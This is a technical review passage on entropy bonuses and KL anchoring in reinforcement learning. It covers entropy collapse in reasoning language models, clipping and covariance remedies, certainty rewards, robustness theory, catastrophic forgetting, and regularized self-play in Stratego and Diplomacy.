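*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to imitation, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations by maximizing a learned reward that distinguishes its behaviour from the expert's. With K tries and N demonstrations, the error is at most a multiple of 1/K + 1/N, ignoring logarithms. The error is again a regularized gap, with the regularization strengths held fixed. Zhou and colleagues say their result complements the slower lower bounds for ordinary imitation and doesn't contradict them.

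Zhao and colleagues also suggest that KL anchoring may help explain why developers can improve very large language models with only tens of thousands of samples. But these models undergo extensive pretraining before reinforcement learning, which alone could explain the efficiency.

### Entropy collapse in language models

A pretrained language model begins reinforcement learning with strong preferences, so early commitment is a particular risk. To teach models to reason, developers use verifiable rewards, which a program computes, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy drops sharply early in training with these rewards and that performance then levels off. They call this entropy collapse. They trained eleven open models from four families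 with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of a run, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

They fitted the relation

R = −a e^H + b,

where R is the score on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants for each model. At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of b − a. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores of the next 200 with a typical error of about 1%. When H is small, e^H is close to 1 + H, which makes the curve nearly a straight line. The share of entropy lost is then roughly the share of the gain achieved, in agreement with the 73% and 76%.

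Cui and colleagues conclude that a model improves by giving up entropy and stops improving when none is left. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) suggests this may happen because, without entropy control, the remaining entropy limits the size of the final gradient. The same effect appears on a small scale in Mei and colleagues' formula, where a nearly deterministic policy has almost no gradient.

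To a first approximation, the entropy of the next-token choice changes by minus the covariance between each token's log-probability and the change in its logit. Raising the logits of tokens that are already likely therefore lowers entropy, while raising those of unlikely tokens increases it. Most of a pretrained model's rewards come from tokens that were already likely, so the covariance stays mostly positive and entropy keeps falling. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, compared successive checkpoints and found that this approximation correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs.

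None of this establishes that lost entropy causes the plateau. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) asks whether the two have any direct causal relation, given conflicting results. A fitted curve can't settle the matter, because successful training lowers entropy anyway by removing wrong answers. Yu and colleagues make this precise by splitting the entropy of a model's complete answers into three parts:

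H = h(p) + p H(correct answers) + (1 − p) H(wrong answers),

where p is the pass rate and h(p) is the entropy of passing or failing.

Suppose half of a model's answers are spread evenly over 100 wrong solutions and half over two correct ones. The total entropy is 3.34 nats. Training that removes every wrong solution lowers it by four fifths, to 0.69, without losing any useful variety. Training that instead shifts all of one correct solution's probability to the other lowers it only to 3.00. A developer watching total entropy would worry about the first run and miss that the second had lost a correct solution.

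Real models also tend to be more uncertain in failed attempts. Yu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six methods and found higher average token entropy in failed attempts than in successful ones at all 12 endpoints they show. When they compared attempts at the same questions, the difference was statistically clear at 10 of the 12.

### Bonuses, clipping and covariance

Cui and colleagues found that neither a plain entropy bonus, the obvious remedy, nor a KL penalty towards the reference model was effective. The size of the vocabulary is one likely reason. If a model spreads just 1% of its probability evenly over 100,000 useless tokens, its entropy rises by about 0.17, whereas the model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had a total entropy of about 0.37 before training. The bonus can therefore strongly reward a model for choosing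 useless tokens, and an answer of a thousand tokens would contain about ten random ones. One of the remedies compared in *Revisiting Entropy* adjusts the weight of the bonus to keep entropy above a threshold, but this doesn't control which tokens the entropy comes from.

A plain entropy bonus may work better when there are fewer options. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a model to pick the first wrong step in a solution, so its only options are the steps and "no error". They add an entropy bonus to prevent premature convergence and choose its strength by watching the training curves for collapse.

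Asymmetric clipping changes the training step instead of the reward. PPO and the related GRPO limit the proportion by which one round of updates can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a good token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The upper limit therefore holds back good but rare tokens, and raising it, as Clip-higher does, lets them rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. In training on math problems with real rewards, tuning the two limits prevented collapse and improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

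Cui and colleagues target the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them alone. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the authors' page in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives these scores in percent:

| Method | 7B: average of seven benchmarks | 32B: average | 32B: AIME 2024 | 32B: MATH-500 |
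|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| with Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

KL-Cov gained an average of 2.0 points with the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model and 6.4 with the 32B model, including 15 points on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Clip-higher gained almost as much on that set but lost 7 points on MATH-500, a broader set of problems. Clip-Cov did slightly worse than GRPO on AMC at both sizes, despite the page's claim of improvements across all benchmarks. The reported averages also aren't plain means of the seven scores, and a plain mean puts Clip-Cov ahead of KL-Cov at 7B. The gains at 32B are large enough that neither point changes the overall conclusion.

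It is less certain whether the extra entropy produced those gains. KL-Cov outscored GRPO while keeping more than ten times as much entropy, but it also changed which tokens drove the updates. *Revisiting Entropy* includes a useful control for this, which discards the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov but picks them at random from those with a positive advantage.

Yu and colleagues' experiment gives a wider comparison, though with only one run per setting. The covariance methods did well again. Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks at 3B (27.75%), and KL-Cov had the best at 7B (35.72%). But the 3B Clip-Cov run finished with one of the lowest entropies of the six. Another method, GTPO, lost almost all its entropy in the first quarter of training but still scored 61.0% on MATH-500 at 3B and 71.0% at 7B, compared with 77.2% for the best method at 7B.

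With Clip-Cov, the 7B model's MATH-500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final result in the required format. Nearly every attempt then failed, which left few differences in reward to learn from.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of such training, reports similarly mixed results. In one group of runs without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy zigzagged. In another, Clip-Cov brought an early improvement, but then the length of the answers collapsed. In a third, entropy was low while the policy sharpened in a useful way. The account advises always reading entropy alongside validation scores.

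### Rewarding certainty instead

In 2025, several groups improved language models by rewarding them for low entropy, which should have made the models worse if their training mainly lacked exploration. According to *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the methods EM-RL and RENT reward confident, low-entropy outputs without checking any answer, and they improved results mainly on mathematical benchmarks. *No Free Lunch* (2025), which examines such internal rewards, notes that scores also rise as entropy falls under verifiable rewards, which makes it less surprising that rewarding low entropy directly can help.

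Minimizing entropy can raise a model's accuracy without teaching it anything new. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Putting all the probability on the most likely answer raises accuracy on that question to 100%. If a wrong answer has 40% and the correct one 30%, the same change reduces accuracy to zero. Minimizing entropy therefore helps on questions where the model's most likely answer is usually right, and these may be common in mathematics for a well-trained model. Exploration can still help when the right answer is still rare.

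Jin and colleagues tested how long the gains from rewarding certainty last when the task is writing code. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four rewards for certainty and compared the results with GRPO, which used rewards from running the programs against tests. With the reward for low token entropy, the model scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after 30 steps, above GRPO's 15.4% at step 100. Then all four certainty methods levelled off or declined, and one fell to 9.3% by step 200. When longer answers were allowed, GRPO solved 17.9% of the problems on a single try at step 80, compared with 14.7% for the better of the two entropy rewards.

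The models had learned to give short answers because short answers look confident. Between steps 10 and 100, their average output shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while GRPO's stayed near 5,300. Words associated with reasoning became rarer and repetition increased. Shortening may also explain some of the early gain, because the main evaluation cut answers off at 8,192 tokens, and a model that averages 7,300 probably often reaches that limit.

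Using more samples or a different sampling temperature changed how soon the collapse happened but didn't prevent it. A period of certainty training also didn't give GRPO a significantly better starting point than the original model. Jin and colleagues recommend using verifiable rewards where possible and certainty rewards only early in training.

### Random search, deterministic use

Most of the evidence for entropy bonuses comes from evaluations that remove the policy's randomness. Ahmed and colleagues set the spread of actions to zero before measuring their robots' performance, explaining that they needed randomness only for exploration and that the deterministic policy would do better. *Soft Actor-Critic* scored its own policy by the mean action and turned off the exploration noise of DDPG and PPO. Yu and colleagues sampled answers at random during training but measured accuracy with greedy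 decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

In these experiments, entropy regularization helps by improving exploration during training. That gives no reason to let the finished system choose at random, and a developer may still want a hard maximizer at the end. Exploration also doesn't require an entropy bonus, since DDPG explores without one.

To show that random choice helps when a model is used, an experiment would have to hold the trained model fixed and compare ways of choosing its outputs. Pass@k comes closer to this because it scores a model on several random attempts, and it can rank models differently than greedy scoring does. In Yu and colleagues' 7B runs, a GRPO variant called DAPO had the best greedy score on MATH-500, at 77.2%. With 64 random attempts per problem, DAPO solved 92.6% and another variant, EP-GRPO, solved 94.8%. But a developer needs some way to tell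 which of the 64 answers is correct to benefit from those extra solutions.

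## Does softening help when conditions change after training?

The robots that scored better with their randomness switched off faced the same task in evaluation as in training. Systems in use often face situations that differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal and then put an obstacle in the way. The policy from standard training always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. A policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes, some of which still reached the goal.

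This benefit depends on keeping the policy random after training. If a developer had replaced the second policy with its mean action, the robot would again have had only one route.

### The adversary in the penalty

Theorists explain this kind of robustness by rewriting the softened objective as a game. The system picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then changes the rewards, within limits, to hurt it as much as possible. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out those limits for KL anchoring. If r is the reward in training, the adversary may substitute any reward r′ that satisfies

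Σ ρ(y) exp((r(y) − r′(y))/β) ≤ 1.

A policy π gets an average reward of at least J(π), its score on the anchored objective, whatever the adversary picks. To see why, we can apply the earlier formula for the maximum of J with the cut, r − r′, as the reward. For any policy, the average cut minus the KL penalty is at most β times the logarithm of the sum above, which the limit keeps at or below zero. The average cut is therefore at most β KL(π‖ρ), which J already subtracts. An adversary that cuts each option by β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) reaches this bound exactly. So J(π) is the worst-case reward of π, and the anchored policy π*, which maximizes J, has the highest worst-case reward of any policy.

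In the three-option example at β = 0.8, the guarantee is 0.23. The worst-case adversary makes every option worth 0.23 by raising A from 0 and lowering B from 1 and C from 2. A hard maximizer always picks C, so its worst case is almost −1.68, which the adversary can reach by raising A and B far enough.

The need to raise some rewards is a serious restriction. The sum is already exactly 1 with no changes, so the adversary must offset every cut with an increase elsewhere. If C alone loses value, even slightly, the new reward is outside the set. This happened when C turned out to be worth −1, and the anchored policy's 0.14 was below the guaranteed 0.23. More generally, because the exponential is convex, any change that lowers the reference policy's average reward is outside the set, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

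The policy with the best worst case also doesn't necessarily do better after a typical change. Suppose A rises by 0.1, which allows C to fall as far as 0.04. If C falls that far, the anchored policy earns 0.31 and the hard maximizer earns 0.04, but if C falls only to 1.5, the anchored policy earns 0.44 and the hard maximizer earns 1.5. A larger β enlarges the set of changes the guarantee covers but lowers the guaranteed reward toward the reference policy's 0.11.

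Eysenbach and Levine earlier described the set for entropy regularization without a reference policy. In their version, the sum starts at the number of options instead of 1, so even the original reward breaks the limit, and the worst-case adversary never lowers a reward. They also argued that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues show that these problems disappear if the analysis uses KL divergence from a uniform policy. The optimal policy is the same, but the set now includes the original reward and grows with β.

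A developer might prefer to choose a penalty based on the changes that seem likely. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of rewards, there is some training reward for which an entropy-regularized policy is the most robust. But the proof constructs that training reward from the logarithm of the robust policy's own probabilities, so the developer would have to find that policy first.

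For some collections, the robust policy is deterministic. If each option's reward can vary only within its own fixed range, each option has a fixed worst case, and the best policy picks the option whose worst case is highest. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) note in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that the same holds in tasks with many steps. Randomizing helps when the adversary's limit applies to the options jointly, so that no single change can be the worst for all of them.

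### When actions have different effects

An obstacle changes the dynamics, meaning which states follow from which actions. Derman and colleagues prove that a penalty on the policy alone is equivalent to uncertainty about rewards and doesn't cover uncertain dynamics. The damage from an unexpected transition depends on how much worse the new state is, so the penalty has to include the values of states. If the reward can be off by a distance a and the transition probabilities by a distance b, the penalty in each state is

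(a + γ b ‖v‖) ‖π‖,

where γ is the discount factor, ‖v‖ is the overall size of the state values and ‖π‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest for an even choice. Entropy and KL penalties have no counterpart to the term with v.

The equivalence greatly reduces computation. In Derman and colleagues' test on a 5-by-5 grid, planning with this penalty took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for ordinary planning and 98 to 119 seconds for solving the worst-case problem directly. The proof that planning converges requires the uncertainty about dynamics to be small, and even smaller when planning over a long horizon.

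Eysenbach and Levine do prove a result about dynamics for ordinary entropy regularization, but it comes with conditions. To guarantee good performance on a positive reward r, the developer must train on a more pessimistic reward,

(1/T) log r + (entropy of the next state),

where T is the number of steps. Computing the second term generally requires a good model of the dynamics. The result is also only a lower bound on the worst case, and Derman and colleagues call the connection weak.

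The set of dynamics limits how much rarer a previously common transition can become. The limit is looser for policies with more entropy, so the developer can enlarge the set with a stronger entropy bonus. But the definition divides each transition's old probability by its new one, and that ratio is infinite if a solid obstacle makes a previously possible movement impossible. So, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover the puck and the obstacle, and the experiment is evidence independent of the theorem.

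Eysenbach and Levine also trained policies to insert a peg into a hole, with and without an entropy bonus, and then searched for the displacement of the hole that hurt each policy most. Both kinds of policy succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy with the bonus succeeded, and beyond that neither did. In another experiment, they knocked a puck sideways in the middle of an attempt, and only the policy with the largest weight on the entropy bonus could cope with large displacements. Entropy-regularized policies also needed a large weight to match methods designed for robustness on robots whose masses had changed.

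Adding noise to a deterministic policy after training worked less well than training with entropy regularization. In a navigation task with costly regions, the entropy-regularized policy acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly in open space. When a new obstacle appeared in the open space, this policy often found a way around it. A deterministic policy with enough added noise could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly regions along the way.

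The two policies in the puck task were trained with different algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic and the deterministic TD3, so the entropy bonus may not explain the whole difference. The large entropy weights that did better in these tests are also risky in tasks that need precision, where future entropy can mislead training. Zhang and colleagues observe that most recent work on learned robot control still uses methods without an entropy objective, often PPO after imitation learning.

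### Hidden uncertainty

Randomness can help even without an adversary. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that an agent trained in only a few environments faces hidden uncertainty when it enters a new one, even if it can see everything relevant.

Suppose an agent must leave a room with two doors, only one of which opens. A picture on the wall shows which one, and the agent learned to read every picture in its training rooms correctly. In a new room, its training justifies only 60% confidence that the left door opens. It can retry any number of times, but it has no memory, so it follows the same rule at every attempt.

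If the rule is deterministic, the agent tries the left door forever. It gets out immediately 60% of the time and is stuck for good the other 40%. If it flips a coin at each attempt, it always gets out eventually, after two attempts on average. When it picks the left door with probability p, the average number of attempts is

0.6/p + 0.4/(1−p),

which is lowest, at 1.98, when p is about 0.55. An agent with memory does better than any of these. It tries the left door and then, if necessary, the right one, which takes 1.4 attempts on average and never more than two. And if the agent had only one attempt, randomness would be no use, because always picking the left door would give it the best chance.

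Ghosh and colleagues derive the general rule that, in such guessing tasks, an agent without memory should pick each option with probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the option is right. They also tested agents that had to keep guessing the label of a clothing picture until they were correct, losing a point for each mistake. A standard algorithm learned a deterministic policy that repeated its first wrong guess indefinitely. Guessing at random after a first mistake did better on new pictures, as did trying the labels in order of confidence, although all three policies did equally well on the training pictures.

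An entropy bonus produces randomness, but the amount doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about. In the room, the odds under the square-root rule should be about 1.2 to 1 when the agent is 60% sure and 10 to 1 when it is 99% sure. If we treat each attempt as a single choice, the exponential formula gives those odds when β is 4.9 times the difference in reward between the doors in the first case and 0.43 times that difference in the second, so no single β is right for both. Ghosh and colleagues prove that entropy regularization can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy under this kind of uncertainty, although in certain goal-reaching tasks it corresponds exactly to a particular set of beliefs about the reward.

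Hidden uncertainty can also require an entirely different plan. In another of their examples, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map, which it learned to do perfectly for every training zoo, or look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map is better in every training zoo, but looking is better in a new zoo if the robot would read fewer than 95% of new maps correctly. Randomizing how it reads the map would not lead the robot to look through the windows.

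The LEEP method makes a policy more random where it is less certain which action is best. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for its KL divergence from a combined policy. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four assigns, then rescales the results to add up to one. This makes it nearly deterministic where the four agree on an action and more random where they disagree.

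The experiments with LEEP used four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 200 levels and then played the full range of levels, with five runs per method. LEEP clearly beat PPO with an entropy bonus on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it on BigFish, with less variation between runs. With only 50 training levels on Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as training continued and ended below the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. Training an ensemble without LEEP's penalty improved on PPO in Maze but did not match LEEP.

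The PPO agents already had an entropy bonus, so these results don't show whether the bonus helped them on new levels. But they suggest that a generic bonus misses much of the possible gain.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning creates a distribution shift when a developer trains a model on one narrow task and people go on using it for everything else. The model often loses earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Early remedies worked on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Elastic Weight Consolidation, from 2017, penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Weight interpolation instead mixes the two models after training:

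new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

The interpolated model is the old model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1, and the developer can test values in between on both old and new tasks without retraining. A network's outputs don't change in proportion to its weights, so a model with weights halfway between the two might not behave like a compromise between them.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model tracked forgetting consistently across their experiments, even though they measured the divergence only on the new task. The size of the change in weights did not track forgetting consistently. They define the divergence as KL(ρ‖π), with the two policies in the opposite order from the penalty in KL anchoring.

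They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. To measure what the language models had forgotten, they used six general benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, instruction following, programming and other skills. To measure what the robot model had forgotten, they tested it on opening and closing drawers.

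Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new tasks and left the old abilities nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but weakened the old abilities much more, especially when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop elsewhere. Across the language models, a curve based on KL divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates.

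The correlation doesn't show that divergence causes forgetting, so the researchers also built a small experiment where they could control the divergence. They trained a simple network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even picture, so many different labellings were perfectly accurate. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The researchers then calculated which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. (If distance is measured as in KL anchoring, this labelling is Dymetman's filtered model, the original policy with its wrong answers removed.) The resulting network forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the outputs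 of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between accuracy and forgetting, so the trade-off depended on the policy learned rather than the training algorithm.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the source of its training data. The model trains on its own answers, so training mostly shifts probability among answers it already gave, whereas supervised data can pull it towards answers it would rarely have produced. Lai and colleagues, in concurrent work, instead attributed the advantage to learning from wrong answers. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared methods with and without each feature. The methods that used the model's own answers, including one that ignored wrong answers, caused less forgetting and kept the model closer to the original.

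The reinforcement learning runs all maximized reward without a KL penalty and still stayed close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues cite earlier reports that adding a penalty reduces forgetting in language models, and their own results suggest a reason. But if training on a model's own answers already prevents most of the forgetting, a penalty can prevent less of it than the comparison with supervised fine-tuning might suggest.

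## Why do anchored and randomized strategies win some games?

Some of the strongest game-playing systems trained with entropy bonuses or KL anchoring, and some still choose their moves partly at random when they play. They do so even though hard maximization might seem ideal for games, where the rules settle exactly who has won. Games also have real opponents, unlike the imaginary adversary in the robustness theory, and these opponents can study a policy and pick moves that beat it.

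### Rock, paper, scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who notices. Say a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. If the player instead picks rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who knows these probabilities can average s − p per round with rock, r − s with paper or p − r with scissors. These three amounts add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. Picking each option a third of the time is therefore the only strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

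*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability as the average result of a worst-case opponent who plays each side half the time. When exploitability is zero, the two sides' strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

The even mix, which has the highest possible entropy, is unbeatable only because every win counts the same. If rock beating scissors counts double, the unbeatable strategy is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The even mix then loses an average of a third of a point per round to an opponent who always picks rock. Maximizing the worst-case result exactly therefore requires particular probabilities, and randomness beyond that makes the player easier to beat.

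Randomness matters here because the players move at the same time, which game theorists treat as a kind of hidden information. In chess, where both players see everything, being predictable doesn't hurt a player who makes the best move. Hidden information doesn't always make randomness necessary, though. In Dark Hex on a 3-by-3 board, one of Rudolph and colleagues' test games, players can't see each other's moves, but the first player can still win every time. If a random strategy wins every time, so does each deterministic strategy it mixes.

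### Why self-play goes in circles

A system that learns by self-play improves its policy against copies of itself. If the policy favours rock, training shifts it towards paper, then towards scissors and back to rock. Smaller updates don't fix this. A common update multiplies each option's probability by exp(ηq) and rescales, where q is the option's average result against the current policy and η is the step size. Write u for the even mix and π_t for the policy after t updates. Then

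KL(u‖π_{t+1}) − KL(u‖π_t) = log Σ π_t(a) exp(η q(a)).

The policy draws with itself on average, so Σ π_t(a) q(a) = 0. Because the exponential is convex, the right-hand side is positive unless the policy is already even. Each update therefore moves the policy further from the solution.

Magnetic mirror descent, a method from 2023, adds KL anchoring to this update. As Rudolph and colleagues describe it, the new policy maximizes

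Σ π(a) q(a) − β KL(π‖ρ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t).

The middle term is the anchor, and the last term limits the size of the step. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform ρ, each update multiplies a small deviation from the even mix by about

√(1 + η²/3) / (1 + βη).

With a step size of η = 0.3 and no anchor (β = 0), the deviation grows by 1.5% per update and is 4.4 times as large after a hundred updates. With an anchor of β = 0.1, it shrinks to less than a quarter of its original size over the same period. But if η is 1, the deviation grows even with this anchor. For small β, the policy converges only if the step size is below about 6β, so a developer who weakens the anchor must also take smaller steps.

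The anchor also distorts the result when the right mix is uneven. In the version where rock counts double, the stable policy loses 0.13 points per round to its worst opponent at β = 1 and 0.034 at β = 0.1. The loss disappears as β approaches zero, but the cycling returns when β is exactly zero.

Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) prove in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that a self-play method of this general kind approaches a regularized Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their guarantee covers the best policy found during training, which may not be the last.

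Besides softening, averaging is another remedy for cycling. Fictitious play trains each new policy against the average of all earlier ones, and in these games the exploitability of that average goes to zero. Counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving smaller games exactly, also relies on averaging.

### Seven thousand training runs

Researchers long assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning would fail in games with hidden information, so they adapted these averaging methods to neural networks instead. Rudolph and colleagues tested the assumption on five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. They compared seven algorithms, trying 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm in each game and retraining the best five with ten new random seeds. In total, they trained about 7,000 policies and computed exactly how exploitable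 each was.

The three generic methods, including PPO, performed about equally well, and the more specialized algorithms sometimes matched them but never beat them. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have used too little entropy regularization, since the settings that work in these games include more of it than is usual in single-agent tasks.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it in isolation. For the generic methods, the researchers multiplied a positive starting entropy weight by different powers of two, so no run shows what happens without an entropy bonus. They also caution that four of the five games are similar, that they tested only one version of each specialized approach, and that longer training might change the ranking.

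Simple methods have also worked in a larger game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a policy for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, using plain self-play with a reward only for winning or losing (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). After seven days of training on four GPUs, the policy beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The version that played best used a running average of the network's weights over training.

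### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, far too many for the methods that had worked in poker. DeepMind (2022) announced that its DeepNash system had learned the game from scratch and reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, a Stratego website. Julien Perolat and colleagues developed its training algorithm, which added regularization to stop the policy from cycling.

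In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) dispute how strong DeepNash was. They point out that most players had left Gravon by the time DeepNash was tested, and that its opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. Their own system, Ataraxos, played a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history.

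| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games in training | 5.5 billion | 160 million |
| Training cost at 2025 prices | $3.0–4.5 million | under $8,000 |
| Demonstration at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |
| Series against Niemeijer | none | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws |

The DeepNash cost is an estimate by Sokota and colleagues, based partly on one DeepNash developer's memory of how long training took. They asked DeepMind for a match against DeepNash, but DeepNash's code no longer ran.

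The series against Niemeijer was a good test of exploitability because he knew Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos drew its starting arrangements and moves at random from its policy throughout, unlike the robots whose developers switched off the randomness for evaluation.

In training, Ataraxos combined an entropy bonus on how it arranged its pieces with a KL penalty that pulled its moves towards random play. Sokota and colleagues lowered both weights over time, along with the step size for moves. The system stayed weak if they lowered the weights too slowly, but if they lowered them too fast, it improved quickly at first, then lost its entropy, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

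So entropy both helped Ataraxos learn and kept it unpredictable. The same techniques set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game where all players share one score. Some set of deterministic strategies is always optimal in Hanabi, because a random strategy's average score is a weighted average of the scores of deterministic strategies. Any benefit from regularization in Hanabi must therefore come from easier learning.

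### When search trusts its own estimates

Before each move in Stratego, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces, plays out the candidate moves many times and estimates how good each one is. It then updates its policy for that move, with one KL penalty for leaving its trained move network and a smaller one for leaving random play. Sokota and colleagues varied the two weights and measured playing strength in Elo points:

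| Weight on staying near the move network | Weight on staying near random play | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| no search | no search | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| 0.02 | 0.002 | 2218 (2177–2266) |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 2160 (2124–2201) |
| 0.02 | 0 | 2174 (2138–2215) |
| 0 | 0.002 | 1733 (1701–1761) |

Without the anchor to the move network, search made the system 362 points weaker than it was with no search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share. The estimates are based on both sides continuing to play as that network would, so they are only a proxy for the chance of beating a different player. Anchoring the search won more games here because it limited the damage from a flawed estimate, not because winning was the wrong objective.

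### Playing with people

A Nash equilibrium strategy protects a player against every opponent only when there are two players with opposite interests. In games with more players or with partners, a strategy that works perfectly among copies of itself can fail with players who use other strategies.

Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and can pass only if both pull to their right or both to their left. A system trained by self-play, against copies of itself, can settle on either rule and will always pass its copies. But if 95% of human drivers pull to the right, a system that learned to pull left will pass only 5% of them. More training against copies can't correct this, because the system already has a perfect score against them.

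Researchers have seen this failure in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. Success depends heavily on coordination, but in the no-press version players can't exchange messages. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that DORA, a system trained without human data, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the full game with agents other than itself.

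Their remedy is to anchor the system to human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had introduced this approach for search in Diplomacy. Jacob and colleagues train a model to imitate human players, and each player in the search then maximizes J with that model as the reference policy. They prove that the search converges to an equilibrium in which every player does as well as possible given the others' policies and the penalty for departing from the human model. In no-press Diplomacy, the resulting policy predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model and played substantially better against a population of earlier agents. Search without the anchor predicted expert human moves poorly.

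In the road example, an anchor to human drivers with β = 0.2 makes pulling right the only stable outcome of self-play. The system then pulls right more than 99.9% of the time and passes about 95% of people. At β = 0.1, everyone pulling left is also stable, so a system with this weaker anchor could still learn the wrong rule if training started close to it. A hard maximizer trained against the human model instead of copies of itself would always pull right and do very slightly better than the anchored system. The gain from anchoring therefore comes from the information it adds about other drivers.

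Real models of human play are less reliable than this one, which gives the anchored approach an advantage over maximizing against them. Jacob and colleagues observe that in games that require planning, imitation produces players much weaker than the experts they copy. A system that treated such a model as exact would prepare for mistakes that good players don't make. Anchored search corrects many of those mistakes while keeping the human habits that planning alone can't recover.

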